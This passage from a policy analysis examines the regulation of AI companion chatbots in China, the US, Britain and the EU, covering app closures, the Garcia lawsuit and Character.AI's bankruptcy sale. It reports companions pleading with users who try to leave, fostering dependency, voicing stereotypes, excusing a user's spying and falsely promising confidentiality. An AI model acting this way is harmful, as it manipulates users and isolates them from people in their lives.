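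If another law already sets a penalty, that penalty applies. Otherwise the authorities can issue a warning, order corrections and suspend new registrations. If a company refuses to comply or the case is serious, they can order it to stop providing the service and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. The maximum fine rises to 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, if the violation endangers life or health and causes actual harm. These fines are small for a large technology company, so the more serious threats are an order to stop the service and removal from app stores.

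### Why Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao closed their agents

In Chinese apps, an "agent" can be a character with its own conversation history, whose identity, tone and rules the user sets. People had used agents as romantic partners and to imitate dead relatives. Tencent's Yuanbao closed its agent feature on 30 June 2026. On 3 July, ByteDance's Doubao announced that it would close its own on 15 July, the day the measures took effect. Alibaba's Qwen also closed its agent feature on 15 July. Just Security reports that in March Doubao had about 345 million monthly users and Qwen about 166 million.

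The measures did not require any of this. They allow companions for adults, and Doubao's only stated reason was "product function adjustment". Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, blames the cost of compliance and uncertainty about the rules. He says in *AI拟人化新规正式落地，智能体告别“野蛮生长”* (宋 and 温, 2026) that "emotion" means different things to different people, so some companies would rather stop a service than risk a violation. Zhang Linghan adds that platforms had too many user-made agents to check one by one. An engineering professor interviewed in 科技日报's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026) says that long-term memory and fixed characters made these agents particularly risky.

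Companies also had commercial reasons. Doubao began charging for some features in late June, with an emphasis on office work. Romantic characters made by other users add little to such a product. The commentator Tian Feng told Southern Metropolis Daily that separating user-made characters from the main app was the cheapest way to comply.

ByteDance stayed in the market and directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate app for AI characters. Just Security found that Maoxiang's privacy policy of 15 July stated only that the app "may" require age verification. The app's minor mode offered only four characters: three teachers and a homework helper. But minors could avoid this mode by registering with an adult's identity number. Smaller apps also stayed open, so the shutdown may have moved some users from companies with large compliance departments to companies without them.

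### Users who lost companions

Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years, according to ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026). She never got to say goodbye and cried for days. "It was like we were forced to be separated by our parents," she said. Some users deleted the apps in protest or urged others to call the authorities and the companies. Others loaded their chat histories into different apps to try to bring their companions back. Some parents of young users were relieved.

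The measures gave these users little protection. A company that ends a service has to give advance notice if it can, but there is no minimum period, and Doubao gave 12 days. Users have a right to copy their chat histories, and Doubao set 15 October as the last day to view or recover agents' data. But a chat history doesn't fully preserve a companion, because the character's manner also depends on the model behind it. Li said the replacement ByteDance offered was not the same.

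The closures could have helped show whether companions displace friends or make up for a lack of them, because very many people lost their companions without choosing to give them up. Posts about grief on social media cannot settle this question, because people who felt indifferent or relieved had less reason to post. Researchers would have needed to survey users before the shutdown and again some months later, and compare them with people whose apps stayed open.

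### Enforcement up to December 2026

Much of the known enforcement started before the measures took effect. After Southern Metropolis Daily published its tests of companion apps in May, the internet regulator in a district of Hangzhou had EchoMe withdrawn from app stores, and it had not returned by 21 July. Another app, MoMood, suspended its service to make changes, and a third, Zhumengdao, began requiring adults to verify their identity. Tian Feng said a campaign by the Shanghai regulator had removed 14,000 agents that broke the rules.

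Not all apps complied. When 冯 and colleagues returned to one app after 15 July, it had added identity checks but still offered sexualised characters, including a girl of 16, and a story about romance with a younger sister. On 20 July, the national regulator announced a campaign whose targets include AI software that creates unsuitable characters and produces suggestive or vulgar content.

As of December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of fines under the measures, or of cases against a company for aiming to replace social contact. Regulators have mainly acted against sexual content and weak age checks, which an inspector can find by opening the app. The rules on dependence and relationships have so far worked by making companies cautious enough to remove whole features, whether or not a particular companion had harmed anyone.

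### The arguments over the measures

#### The official case and the objection about loneliness

The official argument is that AI companions make human relationships harder. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites experts who think that long immersion in conflict-free conversations weakens people's ability to deal with others. It also cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, over 20% of whom said they only wanted to chat with AI. Chen Liang, a law dean in Chongqing, expects the rules to move companies away from maximising engagement. *Boundaries set for AI companionship* (2026), a feature in the state newspaper China Daily, opens with a 27-year-old woman who lost her temper after someone bumped into her on the subway. She did not call a friend or message her boyfriend. AI companions may well displace human contact mostly in small moments like this.

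The survey cannot show that AI caused minors to withdraw, but the French and American trials offer some support for the official view, since people who talked to AI less fared slightly better on average. Neither trial tested the effect of taking away a companion that someone had relied on for two years.

Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer interviewed by ABC News, made the best case against the rules. When she moved to Chengdu for her first job and knew nobody her own age, she needed someone experienced who would put up with her, "and AI did the work". Song also shares a common suspicion that the government wants women to have more children and sees AI boyfriends as competition. The measures do not mention births. Two scholars interviewed for the article instead attributed the rules to psychological harm and suicides in the United States, and one of them also cited China's tradition of paternalistic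 regulation.

The objection about loneliness is stronger against the shutdown than against the measures themselves, which would let someone in Song's position keep her companion. She is worse off because the rules were so broad that closing the feature was safer for a company than running it well.

#### Monitoring of emotions

The final text no longer requires companies to assess every user's emotions, which seems to be a concession to privacy. But companies must still be able to warn of excessive dependence and recognise users in danger, so in practice they have to keep monitoring conversations. They can also train models on ordinary conversations without the separate consent that the draft required, unless another law prevents it. Xinhua stresses that companies must encrypt the data and may not share it without consent, which protects users from outsiders but not from the company itself.

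Because companies have a duty to alert a contact, their mistakes can harm users. Suppose that 100 of an app's million users are in immediate danger. A detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else would flag 90 people in danger and about 5,000 who are not. If the company called a contact every time, more than 98% of the calls would be false alarms, and some would reveal to a parent what an adult had told only a chatbot. Users who expected such a call might stop confiding in the companion when it could have directed them to help. If trained staff checked each case first, there would be fewer errors, but more strangers would read the conversations.

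#### Vague terms and missing standards

The measures do not say how certain a company must be before it acts. Zhang Linghan considers this the biggest difficulty. Nobody has set a measurable threshold for inducing addiction, or for when a user's emotions call for human intervention, so platforms risk doing too much or too little. Xue Jun adds that private one-to-one conversations are hard for anyone to supervise.

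Standards could supply some of the missing detail. 郭 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, quotes Fan Kefeng, deputy head of a national electronics standards institute, as saying that supporting standards still have to follow. China has therefore issued binding rules before the detailed standards, whereas the IEEE wrote detailed advice that no law enforces. A Chinese standard could define a test for how chatbots respond to goodbyes or an acceptable rate of false alarms. Defining how much attachment is too much would be harder, because a level that harms one person may not harm another.

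In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, the Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the measures for defining concepts loosely and for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups. They propose taking users' mental condition into account. This could protect people whom age-based rules overlook, such as a healthy 40-year-old man who becomes isolated after a divorce. But it would also require companies to judge the mental health of every adult who uses a companion chatbot, which would increase the monitoring that the final text had cut back.

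## Enforcing the guidance in the United States, Britain and the European Union

IEEE 7014.1 has no legal force of its own, and there is no sign that any American state, Britain or the European Union has written it into law. California and New York have laws specifically on companion chatbots, and Britain and the EU are preparing more rules. These deal mostly with suicide, sexual content and telling users that they are talking to a machine. They barely cover stereotypes, unethical norms or offline relationships, so the guidance on those subjects has to be enforced indirectly.

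### California's and New York's laws

California's law is SB 243, published as the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes it as the first such law with protections tailored to minors. New York's law is part of the state's General Business Law. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* and *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) set out its duties, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1703* sets out its penalties.

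| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | If a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and always for known minors | At the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and every three hours |
| Reminder to take a break | Every three hours, for known minors | None |
| Suicide and self-harm | A protocol to prevent harmful content and refer users to crisis services, with details online | A protocol to detect such thoughts and refer users to crisis services |
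| Sexual content | Reasonable measures against explicit images and direct encouragement, for known minors | None |
| Reporting | Yearly from July 2027, on suicide protocols and referrals | None |
| Who can sue | Anyone whom a violation injures | The attorney general |
| What they can obtain | An injunction, lawyers' fees, and actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | An injunction and penalties of up to $15,000 a day |

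New York's statute requires only a notice that the user is "not communicating with a human". McStay has written that the notice must state that the program cannot feel human emotion, but the statute does not require this. Users would learn more from the explanation of weak empathy that the IEEE recommends.

California and New York also define a companion differently. California's definition covers any system "capable of meeting a user's social needs" that can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It excludes bots that people use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT probably falls within the definition, because people also use it for other purposes. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) covers systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping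 up a dialogue on personal matters. It excludes any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so OpenAI could argue that the law doesn't cover ChatGPT.

If a 15-year-old told an app her age and then talked to one of its characters for seven hours a day for 30 days without a single reminder, the app would have missed two reminders a day, or 60 in all. In California, she could recover $60,000 if each missed reminder counted as a $1,000 violation, but the law doesn't define a violation, and a court might count the whole month as one. She would also have to show that the missing reminders had injured her, which is much harder than showing they were missing. New York's law doesn't let users sue, according to National Law Review's *New York Enacts Legislation Regulating Algorithmic Pricing and AI Companions*. The state's attorney general could seek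 up to $450,000 for the same month, but the money would go to a suicide prevention fund.

#### What they leave out

Neither law mentions stereotypes. California's comes closest to addressing unethical norms, with a rule that a companion chatbot should not directly tell a minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. Under either state's law, a chatbot could tell a 15-year-old girl that any boyfriend who loves her will read her messages.

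The break reminder is California's only requirement that addresses chatbots displacing offline relationships. A girl who now spends an hour every evening with her companion chatbot instead of with friends would never see the reminder, because her sessions are too short. Adults would not see one however long the session, because California's reminder is only for minors and New York's three-hour notice does not suggest a break.

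An earlier version of SB 243 would have banned reward systems that foster addictive engagement and required regular audits by independent third parties, according to a California Legislature analysis. An industry coalition led by the trade group TechNet opposed that version, and the enacted law contains neither measure. The audits would have been especially useful because the annual reports to the state cover only suicide and self-harm, not users' relationships.

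### The British plan

In June 2026 the British government announced that it would bar under-16s from social media and restrict chatbots for under-18s. Under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Growing up in the online world* (2026), chatbot services that mainly offer sexualised content will have to keep under-18s out. Other chatbots will not be allowed to offer children features that enable sexually explicit conversation or sexual role-play. The government also promised to restrict "similar intimate functionalities" more widely, without defining them. According to CMS's *AI chatbots and child safety* (2026), the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that Britain would be the first country to bar under-18s from chatbots that mainly offer sexual or romantic role-play. China's ban on virtual partners for minors took effect a month later, before Britain's.

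MLex's *AI chatbots face mandatory breaks for UK users under 18* (2026) reports that the British government added mandatory breaks for under-18s to its planned chatbot restrictions in July. None of these restrictions is in force yet. In *UK under-16s social media ban brings comprehensive curbs* (2026), Osborne Clarke expected ministers to introduce the new measures in spring 2027 through regulations under the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026. Smalley's *UK unveils rules to ban children under 16 from social media* (2026) reports that the government put forward regulations for the social media ban on 8 December 2026, with enforcement expected from 26 May 2027. It is less clear when the chatbot restrictions will follow.

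On the same day, the government opened a seven-week consultation on a separate gap in the law, announced in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The Online Safety Act, Britain's main law on harmful online content, does not cover chatbots that talk to one user at a time. The proposal would let the communications regulator, Ofcom, enforce the act's rules on illegal content against these chatbots, according to The News International's *UK moves to bring standalone AI chatbots under Online Safety Act* (2026). This would help against a companion that incited a crime but would do little about stereotypes, flattery or isolation, which are usually legal.

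### The European Union's rules

Two articles of the EU's AI Act apply to companion chatbots. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It also prohibits systems that distort behaviour in a similarly harmful way by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Article 50 requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

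The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and the act set 2 August 2026 as the start of the disclosure duty. The maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a prohibited practice, and €15 million or 3% for failing to disclose, whichever is higher. These sums are far larger than American states can seek.

The disclosure duty adds little for companions, since someone who subscribes to an AI girlfriend knows it is software. The ban on manipulation is more promising, because it could apply to a companion designed to plead with users who try to leave. But a regulator would have to show that the pleading changed users' decisions and was likely to cause significant harm. It is also unclear whether loneliness counts as a "social situation", so the man who withdraws from everyone after his divorce may not qualify as vulnerable.

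Roeingh (2026) points out in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that nobody designed article 5 with relationships between people and chatbots in mind. The European Commission's proposed KIDS Act, published on 17 September 2026, would address these relationships directly by requiring providers of companions that minors can use to avoid features that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". The duty would also cover general conversational chatbots. This is the closest any of these texts comes to addressing the displacement of offline relationships, but it is only a proposal, protects only minors, and concerns dependency more than lost friendships.

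### How a voluntary document gains force

#### Regulators' codes and purchasing contracts

A law can require companies to follow a named standard, or a regulator can refer to one in a code of practice. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, a company that takes the measures in Ofcom's codes counts as complying with the duties they cover. Companies may use other methods, but this gives them a good reason to follow the codes. If Parliament extends the act to companion chatbots, Ofcom could include remedies from IEEE 7014.1 in its codes, though only for the harms the act covers.

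In the EU, products that meet a "harmonised" standard are presumed to comply with the law. Only three European bodies can write these standards, and the IEEE is not one of them, so one of the three would have to adopt the IEEE's text first. The AI Act uses harmonised standards mainly for high-risk systems, and most companion chatbots are not in that category.

No regulator appears to have used this route for companion chatbots. In July 2026, McStay wrote that his group was briefing parliamentary groups and European regulators on the IEEE document. SB 243 leaves room for a narrower standard, because it requires operators to measure suicidal ideation by "evidence-based methods" but doesn't name any.

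A public body can also make a standard a condition of its contracts. The British government's product-safety guidance for education warns against systems that imply emotions or try to "cultivate personal relationships with users", and a school could put that guidance into its contract for an AI tutor. This is the closest example to a purchasing rule about companionship, but its reach is limited because most people choose and pay for their companion chatbots themselves. Contract conditions would matter more for programmes that give chatbots to older people, because an organisation is the customer.

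#### False claims and certification

A company that falsely claims to meet a standard can break consumer protection law. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive practices, and state attorneys general have similar powers. They could therefore enforce a voluntary standard against any company that advertised its compliance. No regulator appears to have brought such a case over a companion chatbot's claimed compliance with an IEEE standard.

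US states have challenged broader claims about safety. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) quotes a court notice in which dozens of attorneys general said that the company had marketed Character.AI as harmless entertainment "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks". A case about a developer's claim to follow IEEE 7014.1 would be harder to win, because a developer that followed 20 of the 29 recommendations could say that it "follows IEEE guidance" without clearly lying.

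Certification would make the claim more definite, because a certificate can record which version of a product an assessor checked and against which criteria. There appears to be no established certificate based on IEEE 7014.1 for companion chatbots. The audits that California dropped might have created a market for one. Without such pressure, a company has little reason to pay for an assessment it might fail.

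#### Companies' own policies

Companies have used their own published rules far more than any outside standard. According to Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in 2025 and called the step more conservative than its peers' in many respects. The step is also stricter than anything SB 243 requires. In 2026 the company also announced stronger oversight of conversations and more help for users who mention self-harm.

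A company can write such rules quickly and fit them to its product, but it can drop them just as quickly. While the rules remain published, regulators can compare them with the company's conduct, and a false promise about safety or privacy can be a deceptive practice, just as a false claim about a standard can. California makes use of this by requiring operators to post details of their suicide protocols online. No law requires operators to publish a policy on stereotypes or on users' friendships, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company not to have one.

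#### Evidence in negligence suits

To win a negligence suit, a claimant generally has to show that the company owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused harm. A standard can help prove the second point, because it shows that specialists knew about a risk and thought a precaution was feasible. In *The T.J. Hooper*, an American case from 1932, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners fitted radios at the time, but the court held the owners of these two liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

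By the same reasoning, a court could find a company careless for leaving out a safeguard that IEEE 7014.1 recommends, even if no competitor has it. A company that followed the document could cite that in its defence, but the court could decide that following it was not enough. No court appears to have relied on IEEE 7014.1 in either way yet. It came out in June 2026, so it is weak evidence of what a company should have known in earlier years.

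### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In the best-known lawsuit against a companion maker, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in a federal court in Florida in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February after months of conversations with the app's characters. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which had rehired them and licensed the company's technology.

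Garcia's claims included negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices, and product liability for a defective design and a failure to warn. She alleged that the characters had engaged her son in sexual conversations and that he had become dependent on them. She also said he had withdrawn to his bedroom and given up basketball. American law does not allow a claim for lost friendships alone. Garcia used this evidence of displacement to show how badly the app had affected her son.

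Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as it does books, films and video games, and that users have a right to receive that output. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

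The judge also accepted that the app was a product where the claims concerned defects in the app and not the ideas it expressed. A failure to check users' ages, for example, could be a defect. This distinction would allow claims over the absence of many of the remedies in IEEE 7014.1, such as explanations at sign-up and limits on overuse. A claim that a character had expressed a prejudice would be much harder to bring.

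In January 2026 Garcia and the defendants told the court that they had agreed to settle, as did families who had brought similar cases elsewhere. They did not disclose the terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the boy's death, and no higher court ruled on free speech. Another judge could rule differently, so the case is more useful as a model for future complaints than as a precedent. It showed that a family could get past the first free-speech defence and obtain a settlement.

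### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises a sale or reorganisation. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* notes that the company had faced lawsuits from several families.

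A little-known company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. The court scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December on whether to approve the sales, which Character.ai expected to complete at the end of the month.

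Character.AI's asset sale includes people's conversations. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million belonging to minors. Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale, saying that the company had promised users never to sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*). During a consumer group's test, a character posing as a therapist also told the tester that anything shared "stays just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*).

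The states had some success. The court ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). The terms announced after the auction also exclude the accounts and data of under-18s. Adults' chats go to the buyer. The company presents this as a benefit because users can keep their characters and histories, and it probably is one for someone attached to a companion. Doubao's users in China lost theirs when ByteDance closed the feature.

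The buyer's duties to those users are much less certain. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, examined the contract that the two companies signed on 16 November, before the auction raised the price. In it, Character Technologies made statements about users' consent, age checks and dealings with regulators, but these lapsed once the sale closed. The buyer did not commit to any privacy or safety rules after that. The contract also called for a court order clearing the buyer of liability for users' earlier interactions with the app. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found that an earlier draft had omitted all nine conditions that the states wanted. The company has since said in a press release that the buyer will maintain its safety and privacy standards, but the buyer could abandon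 these more easily than terms in a court order.

If a platform is sold in bankruptcy, SB 243 and New York's law will bind the new owner from its first day, because they apply to whoever operates the platform. The old owner's voluntary policies, including its limits on under-18s, will continue only if the buyer adopts them or the court makes them a condition of the sale. People harmed before the sale may be left with claims against the bankrupt company, which also owes other creditors and may be unable to pay a large damages award. Bankruptcy also normally halts private lawsuits against the company, although regulators can often continue theirs.

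### Three breaches and the possible remedies

The three invented exchanges at the start show what these enforcement routes would cover. In each, a companion chatbot ignores one clause of the guidance in a private conversation with an adult.

#### The girlfriend persona

If a girlfriend persona tells a user that Japanese women are brought up to please, he may like the stereotype or not notice it. Japanese women have the most reason to object, but they never see the conversation.

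An outsider can still find and prove the fault by testing matched personas, without access to anyone's chats. But neither state's companion law prohibits the reply, and discrimination law would probably not provide a remedy either, because the product treats its own user well. A woman who read about the test would have trouble showing that the product had injured her personally.

The best remaining route is to challenge false advertising. If the company had advertised that its characters were free of racial stereotypes, an attorney general could use the test results to show that the advertisement was deceptive and seek an order to correct it. Without such a claim, the only pressure on the company would be bad publicity, which was enough to make Meta remove Liv.

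#### The excuse for spying

The man whose companion chatbot excused him for reading his partner's messages has a reason to keep the conversation secret. His partner might learn of it only if he showed her, or if a court ordered him to produce it during a divorce. The company has a copy but would have to search private conversations to find the reply, and an automated search for bad advice would also flag conversations with novelists and victims of spying.

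California's law lets anyone injured by a violation sue, including non-users such as the partner, but the reply doesn't violate the law. She could try suing for negligence, but she would have to show that the company owed a duty to someone who had never used its product, and that the reply affected the user's behavior. He was already reading her messages, so the company would argue that he would have continued anyway.

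Article 5 of the AI Act looks more promising for her because it covers harm to people other than the user, but it requires a manipulative or deceptive technique or the exploitation of a vulnerability. A single flattering reply probably involves neither. A regulator would do better to test the companion with a set of confessions and require changes if it regularly excused them, but none of the regulators discussed here has clear authority to do this for a companion used by an adult.

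#### The quiet Fridays

After a year of quiet Fridays with her companion chatbot, the woman may not connect its messages with the friends she has lost. She could get the messages as evidence, since Character.AI, for example, lets users export their data, but she would find 50 kind messages and no obvious wrongdoing.

A claimant who lost most of her friends while using a companion chatbot would find it close to impossible to prove that the chatbot was the cause, even with good research. Suppose that 5 in every 100 people like her lose most of their friends in a year without a companion, and 7 in 100 do so with one. If the companion caused the two additional losses, the chance that it caused hers is 2/7, or about 29%. Civil courts generally require a claimant to show that her account is more than 50% likely to be true, so on these figures alone all seven would lose their cases.

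A company with a million such users would still have caused 20,000 people to lose most of their friends. Individual lawsuits cannot deal with such a harm unless the product more than doubles the risk. A regulator could, because it would need to prove only the average effect and could order the company to change its product for everyone. But it would need the power to demand a randomised comparison, and none of the laws described here clearly gives it that power when the harm is to adults' friendships.

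The case would be easier if the companion had pleaded with her not to go. She could then point to particular messages, and an assessor could reproduce them with a script. A European regulator could also argue that the pleading was a manipulative technique. Her lost friendships would be evidence of how serious the breach was, but the regulator's whole case would not depend on them.

### Regulating design or content

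Many critics think regulators should focus less on what chatbots say about sex and more on how companies design them. McStay cites the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's criticism that Britain's plan targets content. If the age limit applies only to features "specifically designed to enable sexually explicit interaction", it may not cover general assistants, even when people use them as companions. Among the British teenagers he surveyed, romance and sex were the least common reasons for using a companion, at around 5%, while advice was the most common. A chatbot that says nothing sexual can still tell a lonely teenager that no one else will understand them. Reinecke, Lyreskog and colleagues similarly argue in *The UK plans to ban romantic AI chatbots for under-18s* that young people have bigger worries about AI than romance.

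Design rules are also easier to enforce because inspectors don't have to read users' private chats. They can use a test account to check whether an app sends notifications when a user is away, rewards daily visits or argues when someone says goodbye. In the United States, such rules may also be more likely to survive a free-speech challenge if other courts adopt Judge Conway's distinction between defects in an app and the ideas it expresses. New York legislators have drafted a bill of this kind, which the New York State Senate says would prohibit companion features "considered unsafe for minors". The proposed KIDS Act takes the same approach.

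One objection is that a chatbot's design consists largely of words. An engineer can switch off a notification, but affection is spread through thousands of replies, and Teo and colleagues observe that it often appears without the developer deciding to include it. To enforce a rule against simulating a personal relationship, someone would have to read the replies and judge how warm they are. A company could plausibly call that a restriction on speech, and the federal government might support it. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* describes an executive order that created a task force in the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws, partly on First Amendment grounds.

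Roeingh argues that the European proposal would be hard to apply because nobody has settled how to distinguish dependency from engagement, or how a provider could test for a harm that may take months to appear. The features that might create dependency are often ones that users value. A companion with memory can make a user feel guilty about last Friday, but it can also let a housebound widower talk about his late wife without having to explain who she was.

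These difficulties are smaller for rules about particular conduct. A ban on using guilt, threats or jealousy when a user tries to leave is partly a rule about words, but it is narrow enough for an assessor to apply without a theory of dependency. China's rule that a service must stop promptly when a user asks to leave is another example.

Design rules would do much less about stereotypes and unethical norms. The persona's remark about Japanese women and the excuse for spying are objectionable because of their content, and would be just as objectionable in an app with no notifications, rewards or memory. A legislature that wanted to avoid dictating opinions could instead require companies to test for such replies and publish the results. Companies might also object to being forced to publish unflattering facts about themselves, but the state would not be deciding what a chatbot may say. A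 company that published false results could face an ordinary deception claim.
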